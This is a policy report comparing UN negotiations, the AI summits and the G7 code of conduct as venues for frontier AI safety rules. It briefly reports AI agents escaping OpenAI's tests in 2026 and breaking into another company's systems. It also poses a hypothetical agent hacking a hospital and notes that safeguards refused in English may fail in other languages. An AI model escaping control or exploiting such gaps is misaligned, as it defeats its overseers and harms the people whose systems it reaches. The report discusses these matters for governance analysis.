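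Differences in values make frontier safety harder to agree on than it seems. No government wants terrorists to get help with a biological weapon, or agents to escape their operators' control, but in some countries "safety" covers much more than this. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values", so a safety standard drafted in Beijing could easily include limits on political content. The Dubai text also looked mild, but governments refused it because of how others might later use it. Narrow wording would help, since a test for whether a model assists with pathogens leaves much less room for suspicion than a general standard for trustworthy AI.

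Money also causes conflict, even when a proposal is narrowly worded. The IMO's 2011 efficiency standards set design requirements for new ships, while its proposed carbon price would have moved billions between companies and countries. A common format for AI incident reports is closer to the efficiency standards. A limit on AI training would be closer to the carbon price, except that the United States and China would each have leading national companies to protect.

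Frontier AI also leaves less room for delay than the technologies these agencies have handled. 5G phones worked safely without the ITU's approval, and Japan could try an autonomous ferry in its own waters while the IMO debated what a ship's master is. A frontier model is available in most of the world within days of release, and the agents that got out of OpenAI's tests in 2026 reached another company's systems even though they had not been released. The IMO plans to have its first binding rule for autonomous ships 15 years after it began work. On that schedule, work on frontier AI that started today would produce its first binding rule in 2041.

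## How UN political negotiations have handled fast-moving technologies

The UN's political bodies moved much faster on outer space than the IMO has on autonomous ships. The General Assembly adopted a declaration of principles for states' conduct in space in December 1963, and a treaty containing most of them was in force by October 1967. Advocates of a UN treaty on AI often cite this case, with some justification, because rockets were also advancing quickly and two rival powers built nearly all of them. The UN's later talks on new technologies have mostly been slower, and only one set has produced a treaty.

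| Subject | Talks began | First agreed principles | Binding treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer space | 1958 | 1963 | 1967 |
| State conduct in cyberspace | 2004 | 2013 | None |
| Cybercrime | 2022 | – | Adopted in 2024 |
| Autonomous weapons | 2014 | 2019 | None, draft rules due in 2028 |
| Civilian AI | 2024 | 2024 | None under negotiation |

### Outer space

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957. The UN General Assembly set up a temporary committee on outer space 14 months later, but the Soviet Union boycotted it because Western countries and their allies held most of the seats. A permanent committee, created in 1959, did not meet until November 1961 because the two sides could not agree on how to run it. In 1962 they resolved this by agreeing to make decisions without voting, so that neither side could outvote the other.

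Progress came quickly once the United States and the Soviet Union had settled the main point between themselves. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, both wanted to lower the risk of war. In the summer of 1963 they set up a hotline and, with Britain, banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. That September the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told the UN General Assembly that his government was ready to agree to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit, and President Kennedy welcomed the idea there the next day. The Assembly endorsed it in October and unanimously adopted the broader declaration on outer space in December.

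The declaration also settled a dispute about companies that has a close parallel in AI. The Soviet Union wanted only governments to operate in space, while the United States wanted to allow private firms as well. They compromised by letting companies operate in space if their government authorises and continually supervises them, and answers internationally for what they do. A similar rule for AI would make the United States answerable to other countries for what OpenAI's agents did in the summer of 2026, without requiring international inspectors.

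The United States and the Soviet Union each submitted a draft of the Outer Space Treaty in June 1966, and the treaty opened for signature in January 1967. It needed only five ratifications to take effect, but three had to come from the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. That requirement gave each superpower a veto, and a similar clause in an AI treaty might do the same. But both superpowers wanted the Outer Space Treaty, and it was in force within nine months of opening for signature.

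The United States and the Soviet Union could accept the Outer Space Treaty's ban on nuclear weapons in orbit because neither had stationed any there, and missiles on the ground were cheaper and more accurate. Each could also track the other's launches by radar. A limit on frontier AI would be harder to accept and to verify, because it would have to stop things that American and Chinese companies already do for profit, and neither government can tell from outside what the other's data centres are computing.

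Space law has done less well where the leading powers disagreed. The Moon Agreement of 1979 would have put lunar mining under an international regime, but the United States, Russia and China have not joined it. In April 2024 Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit.

The closest parallel to the understandings of 1963 is what the Center on International Cooperation calls a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents, made around the Assembly's high-level week in September 2026. It sounds closer to the direct communications line, which was also the first step in 1963, than to the ban on weapons in orbit.

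### State conduct in cyberspace

Russia first raised information security in the UN General Assembly in 1998. The first group of governmental experts on the subject, from 15 countries, started work in 2004 and ended it the next year without agreeing on a report. A later group agreed in 2013 that existing international law applies to what states do online, and another agreed in 2015 on 11 voluntary norms, such as not damaging another country's critical infrastructure in peacetime.

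In 2017 the experts could not agree on how the law applies, including whether a state may use force in self-defence against a cyberattack. A year later the Assembly approved two rival processes, a small expert group backed by the United States and a Russian-backed working group open to all states. Governments went back to a single process in 2021, and in July 2025 they agreed to replace it with a permanent one, the Global Mechanism. It held its first substantive meeting in New York on 20–24 July 2026, 22 years after the first experts met.

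UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary from the UN's disarmament research institute, shows that delegations spent much of that week on procedure. Nicaragua and Venezuela, for instance, questioned whether the chair could simply designate the leaders of the two working groups. Some governments had also objected to accrediting outside organisations, and delegations disagreed about whether such objections keep out needed expertise or prevent politicisation.

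Many delegations said AI finds software vulnerabilities automatically, speeds up attacks and lets less skilled attackers take part. But delegations also asked the mechanism not to duplicate the UN's discussions on AI governance. The chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, was in a good position to see the overlap because she had co-chaired the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva two weeks earlier. Either forum could discuss an AI agent that hacks a foreign hospital, but neither is responsible for dealing with such an incident.

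The UN cyber talks produced a directory of officials whom other states can contact about a serious cyber incident. It has operated since 2024, and more than 100 governments have joined. AI governance has no equivalent. Extending the directory to AI incidents would require agreement on what counts as one, but hardly any new infrastructure. The norms agreed in the talks have probably had less effect. No one checks whether states follow them, and many still attack each other's networks.

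### The cybercrime convention

Governments needed five years to agree on a cybercrime treaty. In December 2019 the General Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to start work on Russia's proposal for one. The United States and the EU opposed this, preferring to build on the Budapest Convention, a 2001 Council of Europe treaty open to non-members. They took part anyway, partly to limit how far the new treaty went. Talks opened in February 2022, four days after Russia invaded Ukraine, and finished in August 2024. The Assembly adopted the convention without a vote that December.

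The drafters of the UN cybercrime convention could borrow clauses from the Budapest Convention and from older UN treaties on corruption and organised crime, an advantage AI negotiators would lack. The rules of procedure also allowed a two-thirds vote if consensus failed, so no single country could hold up the text. Iran asked in the last session to delete a clause protecting human rights, and lost by 102 votes to 23. Human rights groups and technology companies still opposed the convention. They objected that it obliges governments to help each other collect electronic evidence on any crime that carries a sentence of four years or more, which in some countries includes criticising the government.

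About 70 states, including China, Russia and the United Kingdom, signed the UN Convention against Cybercrime in Hanoi in October 2025, as did the EU. The United States did not sign there. The convention takes effect 90 days after the 40th ratification, which has probably not happened yet. The UN convention on organised crime also needed 40 ratifications, and took almost three years to come into force.

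The November 2026 committee vote on Russia's AI governance draft split in almost the same proportions as the 2019 cybercrime vote. The draft does not start treaty talks, but the cybercrime case suggests that Western governments cannot count on such a process ending because they voted against it. Many of them signed the cybercrime convention less than six years after the 2019 vote.

### Autonomous weapons

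Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a person choosing each one. States agreed in November 2013 to discuss them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Informal meetings began in 2014, a formal expert group followed in 2017, and in 2019 the parties endorsed 11 guiding principles.

Work then slowed, largely because the group decides by consensus, so any party, including Russia, the United States or India, can block a text. Its latest mandate, to formulate elements of an instrument by consensus (UN, 2025), left open whether that instrument would be a treaty. During one week in March 2026, the number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft rose from over 40 to over 70, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. The campaign Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66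 parties to the convention among them, roughly half of all parties. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a UN transcript.

The parties agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing rules on autonomous weapons. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026) reports that experts have two years to draft a text and that governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had wanted a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules. Guterres had called in 2023 for a binding treaty by the end of 2026. If the experts meet their deadline, the text will arrive 15 years after governments decided to take up the subject, and any ratifications will come later.

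The General Assembly can adopt a treaty by vote when a conference fails to reach consensus. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked agreement on the Arms Trade Treaty at a UN conference. Its supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it days later by 154 votes to 3, and it entered into force in December 2014. Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons have made some preparations for a similar move. An Assembly resolution of December 2024, which passed by 166 to 3, set up consultations in New York. But the countries that make most of these weapons could stay outside such a treaty. China did not join the Arms Trade Treaty until 2020, and Russia has never signed it.

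### From the first AI resolutions to the Dialogue

The General Assembly began its work on AI with two resolutions adopted by consensus in 2024, one proposed by the United States (78/265) and one by China (78/311). Because neither country objected, the Assembly could move on quickly to setting up institutions.

The ideas for those came mostly from the High-level Advisory Body on AI, which published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. The advisory body proposed a scientific panel that would also issue quarterly digests and special reports on new risks, and a policy dialogue twice a year. It considered a new international AI agency but decided it was too early for one. In *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) credit the report with prompting both of the bodies that now exist. Their own organisation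 had proposed a panel to the advisory body in 2023, so they have a reason to view the outcome favourably.

Days after the report, world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation attached to a wider declaration called the Pact for the Future. In it they decided to create the Panel and the Dialogue but left the terms for later, and settling those took much longer.

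| Date | Step | Months since the first resolution |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Resolution 78/265 | 0 |
| July 2024 | Resolution 78/311 | 3 |
| September 2024 | Advisory body's report and Global Digital Compact | 6 |
| August 2025 | Resolution 79/325 sets the terms | 17 |
| February 2026 | Assembly appoints the Panel | 23 |
| July 2026 | First Global Dialogue | 27 |
| May 2027 | Second Global Dialogue | 37 |
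| September 2027 | Review of the Compact | 42 |

This is quick by UN standards, and far quicker than the talks on cyberspace or autonomous weapons, but slow compared with the technology. Tanner and colleagues report the Panel's estimate that the length of software task AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, that length grew roughly eight- to fortyfold between the decision to hold a Dialogue and the Dialogue itself.

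### What the negotiators took out

Costa Rica and Spain led the talks on the terms, which ran from January to August 2025. The UN published most of the drafts, the later ones as *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), so readers can trace what happened to each idea. Governments argued longest over what the process should lead to.

| Version in 2025 | Who chooses the Panel | What governments would produce on AI governance |
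|---|---|---|
| 28 February (outline) | A selection committee | Non-binding outputs |
| 19 March | Secretary-General appoints 20 experts, Assembly elects 40 advisers | A summary by the co-chairs |
| 15 May | An independent committee of 20 | A declaration for the Assembly to adopt |
| 4 June | Secretary-General proposes 40 members, Assembly appoints them | A chapter in the 2027 review of the Compact |
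| 24 June | Same | A separate resolution before the review |
| 17 July | Same | A negotiated declaration |
| 26 August (adopted) | Same | "Common understandings" |

In a letter to all governments, Costa Rica's ambassador, Chan Valverde (2025), and her Spanish colleague put the July draft, which was supposed to be final, under a silence procedure. The draft would stand unless somebody objected by 1 p.m. the next day. At least one government evidently did, because the text that the Assembly adopted in August replaced "negotiations" on a "declaration" with "consultations" on "common understandings", which a government can accept without signing anything.

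The negotiations also removed two provisions that matter for safety. The UN's February outline, *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), would have had the Panel scan for future developments and "offer early warnings on rapidly evolving AI technologies". Under the final resolution, its task is only to synthesise existing research. The Panel can still publish thematic briefs when it likes, and it used one to report on the summer's break-in, so in practice it has recovered some of the warning role. The May draft proposed a "Plenary on AI", a standing twice-yearly meeting of the Assembly to discuss the Panel's work, according to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. The plenary was gone by June, and the Panel's co-chairs may instead brief the Assembly up to twice a year.

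The third restriction, the exclusion of military AI, came from the Compact, which covers only the non-military domain. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) made it explicit by limiting both the Panel and the Dialogue to non-military AI. This made agreement easier, because military powers had little to fear from either body. But a frontier model that finds software flaws is equally useful to a company, a criminal or an army. Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) warned that the limit could exclude many such dual-use systems. The UN now discusses the same models in the Global Dialogue, the cyber mechanism, the talks on autonomous weapons and the Assembly's committee on arms control.

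Some changes strengthened the text. The final version requires candidates for the Panel to disclose conflicts of interest, which the early June draft only encouraged. It also requires donors' contributions to be public.

The drafts don't show which governments asked for which change, but Global Partners Digital reported in June 2025 that the Group of 77 and China were not ready to support the text because they wanted institutions that put help for developing countries first and kept governments in charge. The early June draft lacked the final resolution's long paragraph on capacity-building, which was what most Assembly members wanted from the deal.

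### Two days in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue met on 6–7 July 2026, and sources differ on how many people attended. At the closing session, the Estonian co-chair, Rein Tammsaar, cited more than 4,200 registered participants from nearly 170 states, according to the transcript in the UN's *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives over 170 countries. The co-chairs' later summary lists more than 3,000 participants, 163 national delegations and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The larger participant figure probably counts registrations and the smaller one attendance. The UN website also uses 163, which would mean that about 30 member states did not attend.

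The programme covered four themes: the opportunities and effects of AI, the divide between rich and poor countries, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights with human oversight. Guterres named safety, red lines, capacity and transparency as his priorities, according to IISD, a sustainable development institute. He also condemned "killer robots", which the Dialogue has no mandate to discuss.

In *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on the European Journal of International Law's blog, EJIL: Talk!, three scholars of law and governance examined delegations' published statements on AI and concluded that a human rights approach to AI divides governments. They found no mention of human rights in the statements of the Group of 77 and China, Türkiye or Japan, while the EU, Australia and Uruguay explicitly based their approach on human rights law.

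That may overstate the division a little. A speech of a few minutes leaves out many things a government supports, and Japan has signed many texts on AI and human rights elsewhere. The Group of 77, which includes Uruguay, has more than 130 members, and its silence reflects what they could agree to say together. Some would say more on their own. But the Dialogue also works by consensus, so a large group's joint position matters more than its members' separate views.

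Their common theme was access to technology. The scholars think this theme is the most likely to produce commitments because it suits the UN's long-standing work on development. Russia's deputy minister complained that those who control models, cloud services and chips sometimes restrict access to them, and offered to share Russia's experience of developing its own models. Chile's minister called for common standards and strategic partnerships. The American adviser emphasised adoption and economic growth, which did not conflict with what poorer countries wanted.

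Institutions were also working to widen access to AI. On the second day, the ITU, UNESCO and the UN Development Programme presented an improved online catalogue of the UN's AI projects, which lists fellowships and training for governments. UNESCO's representative said that UN bodies were running 623 capacity-building initiatives, though only 87 involved more than one body. Each initiative has staff and an organisation responsible for it, but the projects are small and how much they achieve is open to doubt. Research centres from several regions had also drawn up a framework for sharing expertise and computing power, and Guterres announced a global fund for AI.

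Safety had much less of this. According to a UN transcript, Rebecca Finlay, who co-chaired the safety session, reminded delegates the next morning that Guterres had asked for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to verify them. Tammsaar said afterwards that the session had come back to a shared minimum baseline and common technical standards, but no one was assigned to write either. The scholars found that the statements offered very little on which forum should keep AI from becoming a danger to peace or security. Romania came closest by welcoming the talks between the leading AI powers, which take place outside the UN. In September, Finlay argued in *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026) that the roadmap for dealing with AI's risks already exists. The Dialogue has not yet assigned anyone to follow such a roadmap.

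Five coalitions of civil society groups had tried to make the outcome more specific. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), they jointly asked the co-chairs to call for bans or moratoria on certain uses of AI, including meaningful help with making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. They also wanted more direct exchange with governments, which they said had been limited.

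The Dialogue's only formal product is an 18-page summary that the co-chairs published on 8 September, and it binds nobody. It finds four areas of emerging convergence, which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists:

- AI has great promise for development if governments weigh its risks and build countries' capacity.
- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills decide who benefits, so investment and cooperation are essential.
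- Human rights, and especially the protection of children, need attention throughout an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

Safe and trustworthy AI was one of the four themes, but none of the four areas of convergence is devoted to it, and none mentions red lines or frontier systems. Child protection did well, probably because governments that disagree about human rights can still agree on it.

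### New York, May 2027

The second Dialogue will take place on 3–4 May 2027, alongside the UN's annual forum on science and technology for development. On 16 October 2026, the President of the General Assembly appointed two UN ambassadors, Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea, as co-chairs. The Panel will present its next annual report at the Dialogue.

Williams and Cha have a harder job than their predecessors, who only had to summarise. The resolution requires the new co-chairs to hold consultations among governments and agree on common understandings about the priorities for international AI governance. These will feed into the review of the Global Digital Compact, which the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) dates to September 2027. The first co-chairs warned that views still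 differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", which make up nearly everything the understandings are supposed to cover. The review can also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue on their present terms. Under the resolution, the Dialogue meets every year, but a place is set only for 2026 and 2027, and some of the experts quoted by Tanner and colleagues take this to mean that only one more session is certain.

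At Bridgetown, Guterres asked for a multilateral framework by November 2027, which sets a second deadline two months after the review. He leaves office at the end of 2026, so his successor will inherit that deadline. Governments could use the common understandings as a first draft of the framework, but they would have to be willing to go further than they did in August 2025, when they turned down a declaration.

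### What the Assembly does reliably

The General Assembly is good at getting governments to take a subject seriously. Most leaders raised AI at its 2026 high-level week, and almost none had a few years earlier. Much of that change is due to the technology itself and would have happened without the UN, but the annual debate gives a minister from a small country a reason to have a position on AI.

The Assembly also creates lasting bodies. Its outer space committee of 1959 still meets, and the cyber talks became permanent even though two expert groups failed. It set up a scientific panel on AI without a treaty, despite American opposition to the panel's membership. No summit host could have given such a body the same standing with 193 governments. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) points out that the universal membership behind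 this standing also makes it harder for members to agree on anything beyond the lowest common denominator. One participant in the July discussion that Tanner and colleagues report thought the UN would do best to coordinate existing institutions, like the conductor of an orchestra, and leave new rules to others.

Whether UN negotiations produce binding rules has depended heavily on whom the rules would restrict. The cybercrime convention gives governments more power over suspects, and most governments were willing to adopt it even though the United States had voted against starting negotiations. A ban on autonomous weapons would restrict governments' own armies, and negotiations on it have moved only as fast as the main military powers allowed. A treaty that obliged every state to prosecute people who use AI to make biological weapons would resemble the cybercrime convention, and the General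 Assembly might complete it in five years. A treaty that limited how the United States and China train their most capable models would resemble the ban on weapons in orbit, except that both countries would be giving up something they want.

The General Assembly is weakest at turning a proposal made in a speech into a draft text. In July 2026, Guterres asked the Dialogue for common baselines for frontier systems. Resolution 79/325 does not assign the drafting to the Panel, which may not prescribe policy, or to the new co-chairs, who have to find out governments' priorities.

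## What the AI summits and the G7 have produced

A summit host has an easier job than the General Assembly's co-chairs because it can write a specific text itself and needs agreement only from the people it chooses to ask. In May 2024, the British and South Korean governments, co-hosts of the Seoul summit, got 16 AI companies to promise to decide in advance which risks would make them stop developing or deploying a model. That is probably still the most specific result any international venue has produced on frontier safety. The hosts of the next two summits had other interests.

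### Four summits in 27 months

| Summit | Promises by companies | Institutions and funds |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | To let governments test new models before release | British and American safety institutes, an international scientific report |
| Seoul, May 2024 | To publish safety frameworks with thresholds for severe risk | A network of safety institutes |
| Paris, February 2025 | None on frontier risk | Current AI, a foundation for public-interest AI with an initial $400 million |
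| New Delhi, February 2026 | To publish data on how people use AI, and to test models in more languages | A shared collection of AI projects for other countries to copy |

The Bletchley Declaration was the first text in which governments jointly accepted that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The summit also led to the creation of the British and American AI safety institutes and the commissioning of the scientific report that Yoshua Bengio now leads. *The AI Summit Series*, by GovAI, a British research centre on AI governance, counts both among the "striking outcomes" of the first two summits.

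Companies that signed the Seoul commitments agreed to manage the risks of their frontier models, hold themselves accountable for doing so, and be open with outsiders about their methods, according to *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws and policies. The commitment to manage risks was the most demanding. Each company would define the point at which a severe risk became intolerable and explain how it would keep its models below that point. If it could not do so, it would not develop or release the model. Each would publish this framework before the Paris summit. The signatories included the Chinese developer Zhipu, although China's government did not sign the ministers' statement that week.

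In that statement, ministers from 27 countries and the EU promised to propose shared risk thresholds, also in time for the Paris summit. The thresholds would have set the level of risk governments were willing to accept, so that each company did not have to decide alone. The summit did not produce any shared thresholds.

France organised its summit around five subjects: public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. The biggest announcements were President Macron's €109 billion of mostly private investment in French AI and the European Commission's plan to raise €200 billion. In the final statement, the signatories praised the earlier summits and noted the companies' promises in a single sentence, without assessing which companies had kept them. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from a British defence think tank, complained of a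 turn to "boosterism".

India opened its summit to the public. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) gives 600,000 recorded participants, compared with about 100 at Bletchley and a little over 1,000 in Paris. A Brookings article published a few weeks earlier gives 300,000, and the larger figure may count people more than once if they came on several days. The Brookings article describes the event as "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference". One of India's seven working groups dealt with safe and trusted AI. The declaration describes secure and robust AI as the foundation of public trust and economic benefit, which makes safety a condition for wider adoption of AI.

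India also used the week to join Pax Silica, the American-led supply chain group, and to attract investment, which Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) put at about $200 billion. Officials issued principles on energy-efficient AI, according to IAPP's newsletter for privacy professionals, *Notes from Asia Pacific region*.

The New Delhi company commitments are voluntary, like those from Seoul, but concern different problems. Under the first New Delhi commitment, companies publish anonymised statistics on how people use their systems, to help governments follow the effects on jobs, skills and productivity (Global Government Forum, *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*). Under the second, they test their models in more languages and cultural settings. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) welcome this as the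 first commitment of its kind in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*.

Fortune calls both of them safety commitments, though the label fits the first poorly. The second is more relevant to frontier risk than it sounds, because the safety institutes' joint tests found that models' safeguards worked better in some languages than in others. A request that a model refuses in English might therefore get an answer in another language. Companies that tested only for fluency would miss this weakness.

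### Which companies kept the Seoul promise

The companies had until the Paris summit in February 2025 to publish their frameworks. Of the 16 original signatories, six met the commitment, four met it partly and six fell short, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). xAI, Elon Musk's company, published a draft just in time and promised a final version within three months, but took six months to publish it.

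More companies published frameworks after the deadline. Four companies had joined the commitments after Seoul, bringing the total to 20 signatories. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with a published framework by the end of 2025. Zhipu and the French developer Mistral were among the signatories without one. Most of the companies with the strongest models at the time had kept the promise, at least on paper.

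The frameworks were poor by the standards of other dangerous industries. SaferAI, a French risk-management non-profit, graded the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria, many of them drawn from fields such as nuclear power and aviation, and gave them scores from 8% to 35%. Most companies had neither put a number on the risk they would accept nor specified when they would pause development, although thresholds were the main point of the Seoul promise. SaferAI estimated that a company could reach 52% by copying the best part of every framework.

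Companies have a reasonable defence against some of this criticism. Engineers can estimate how often a valve fails because many valves have failed, but nobody has comparable data on AI-assisted pandemics, so a company that published a precise probability would be making it up. The lack of data doesn't excuse vague wording about when to pause, though, because a company can tie a pause to a test result without estimating any probability.

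Companies can also weaken their published frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to say that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The companies had made their commitments jointly so that none would have to fear being the only careful one, and this change defeats much of that purpose.

The British and South Korean governments announced the Seoul commitments but gave no one the authority to settle disputes over whether a company has complied. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the full safety report only some weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the commitments, and the company replied that it was honouring them.

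### Which promises became law

The EU has turned most of the Seoul promise into law. Its AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks, and the code of practice explains how. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a memo for governments by 30 researchers, says the code's drafters built on commitments from the summits. A developer that follows the code writes a safety framework, sets its own risk levels, sends the framework to the European Commission and goes ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that break the Act up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

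California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. California's law makes companies describe their thresholds, but it doesn't require them to withhold a model that crosses one, and the state can't punish a company for writing a lax framework.

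It is hard to say how much credit the Seoul summit deserves, since EU negotiators had settled the main terms of the AI Act five months earlier. But California's legislators noted in SB 53 that developers had already adopted such frameworks voluntarily and that their reporting was uneven. Companies that had written frameworks could hardly argue that writing one was impossible. This seems the best case for voluntary promises at summits, and it depends on a legislature writing them into law.

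### Why the series moved away from safety

The focus of the AI summits shifted from existential risk at Bletchley to AI's real-world impact in New Delhi (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Each host pays for its summit and sets the theme, so the agenda follows national interests. Britain wanted to lead on safety, France wanted investment in its own AI companies, and India wanted AI for development and a larger say for countries like itself. American politics reinforced the shift. In Paris, Vice President Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". But France had chosen the five subjects for the Paris summit before Donald Trump won the November 2024 election, so his administration cannot have started the shift.

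The summits also suffered from the lack of a permanent secretariat. No staff followed up on the ministers' promise on shared thresholds between Seoul and Paris, and no one was assigned to report on the companies' frameworks once the deadline came. Shortly before the Paris summit, GovAI's *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit* urged governments to track progress on past commitments, but the French hosts did not take that up. A small permanent team could have given delegates a list of overdue promises, but it couldn't have made France care about them. The UN's Global Dialogue has a permanent secretariat, and frontier safety got little attention there too.

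The wider agenda also raised the number of signatories, from 29 at Bletchley (including the EU) to about 90 in New Delhi (including the United States and China). Many of the new signatories would have had little reason to attend a meeting about models they don't build. A poorer country may reasonably care more about whether AI works in its languages than about a risk that American engineers are supposed to control.

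As Brookings points out, though, the additional countries signed a text that asks for much less and refers to "voluntary" and "non-binding" frameworks. The expansion was also uneven. Alanoca and Okolo report that the hosts kept civil society groups out of the main discussions on the day the chief executives attended, and that the dates clashed with Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan.

The wider summit series is better for keeping AI on leaders' agendas and sharing its benefits, but it has so far been worse for frontier safety, because neither the Paris nor the New Delhi summit added a promise about dangerous capabilities to those made in Seoul.

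### Proposals for repairing the series

Velasco and colleagues' memo of January 2025 tries to keep both the breadth and the original subject by splitting the summit into two tracks. The first would deal only with the governance of advanced AI, which the memo defines much as the Bletchley Declaration defined frontier AI. The second would cover public benefits and would be open to many more countries. The memo also proposes these changes:

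- Countries in the first track would bid to host, with the turn rotating among regions and a decision two years ahead.
- The previous, current and next hosts would plan together, following a roadmap that covers several years.
- A small core team would stay on from one summit to the next, while each host added its own staff.
- Officials and technical experts would meet between the annual summits to follow up on earlier promises.

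The memo names 16 possible members of the first track, including the United States, China, India, the United Arab Emirates and the EU, but none from Africa or Latin America. Its reasoning is that a small group can reach agreements, and that the UN already gives everyone a forum for broader questions. Excluded governments are unlikely to be satisfied with this, since advanced AI will affect them too. The memo would also bring the leading AI companies into the first track, perhaps as observers. Two of its 30 authors worked for Google DeepMind, which would gain a seat. Not every author endorsed every recommendation.

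In July 2026, a smaller group from the same Oxford Martin initiative returned to the subject in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026). The group found that the series still relied on informal arrangements, agendas set by the host and an improvised secretariat. It again called for two tracks, a more durable secretariat, coordinated agendas and separate technical meetings, so that larger public events would not crowd out work on frontier AI.

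Governments have adopted only the easiest of these ideas, naming hosts early. In New Delhi, Switzerland confirmed that it would host the 2027 summit, and it plans to work with the United Arab Emirates, the 2028 host, according to Swissinfo. Switzerland had also prepared its bid in close collaboration with India, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026). So three successive hosts are at least talking to one another, much like the planning group the Oxford memo had in mind.

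The 2025 memo described the summits as a faster complement to the UN's Global Dialogue, which did not yet exist, with the two exchanging information and coordinating their dates. Bengio, who signed both Oxford papers and co-chairs the UN's Scientific Panel, is now a member of both. But a formal link would have a drawback for each side. The General Assembly's majority might see a 16-member track as a way around the UN, and the United States, which opposes standing bodies on AI, might object to a summit that reported to the Dialogue.

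### Geneva, June 2027

The fifth summit will take place at the Palexpo exhibition centre in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, about seven weeks after the second Global Dialogue in New York. Its theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The Swiss government has set two priorities: prosperity for all, and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. The outline does not mention frontier models, but the government says it left the framework open enough to take account of new developments. After the incidents of 2026, other governments could fairly ask it to use that flexibility.

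Fabiola Gianotti, who directed the particle physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, is the summit's delegate, responsible for shaping its direction and attracting senior participants. Her experience running an institution in which rival countries share expensive equipment might help with joint testing of models. In the months before the summit, governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups can take part in a series of open consultations called "Road to Geneva" events. The Oxford paper proposed narrower working meetings on frontier AI, at which officials would check whether past promises had been kept.

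At the first Global Dialogue, the Swiss minister Albert Rösti said that Switzerland wanted the Geneva summit to work on how all countries, including developing ones, can take part in AI. He also wanted closer connections between rule-making, science and practical uses, as La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reports. La Télé, a regional broadcaster, reported in August that the budget is nearly six million Swiss francs and that the government says sponsors must have no influence. That should answer some of the complaints about corporate dominance in New Delhi. Alanoca and Okolo add that Geneva is one of the most expensive cities in the world and that many participants will need help with visas and costs, which rules on sponsors won't fix.

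### The G7's code of conduct

On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, the G7 leaders published a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. It came out of the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan had started that May as G7 president. The code asks companies to take 11 kinds of action, including testing for risks throughout a model's life, watching for misuse after release, reporting what their systems can and cannot do, sharing information about incidents, protecting model weights, and helping users recognise AI-generated content. It is broader than the Seoul commitments, but it sets no thresholds and has no deadline. Japan later organised a group of about 50 supportive governments, which extended the code's reach somewhat beyond the G7.

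The G7 added a reporting scheme, which the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, launched at the Paris summit. Companies answer a questionnaire about how they apply the code, and the OECD publishes their answers without checking whether they are true. Twenty organisations took part in the first round in 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and several small firms, but no Chinese developer did.

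A shared questionnaire is still useful because readers can compare companies' answers to the same question. Brookings helped evaluate the first responses, recommended ways to improve the questions and disclosures, and reported in March 2026 that a second version was under way.

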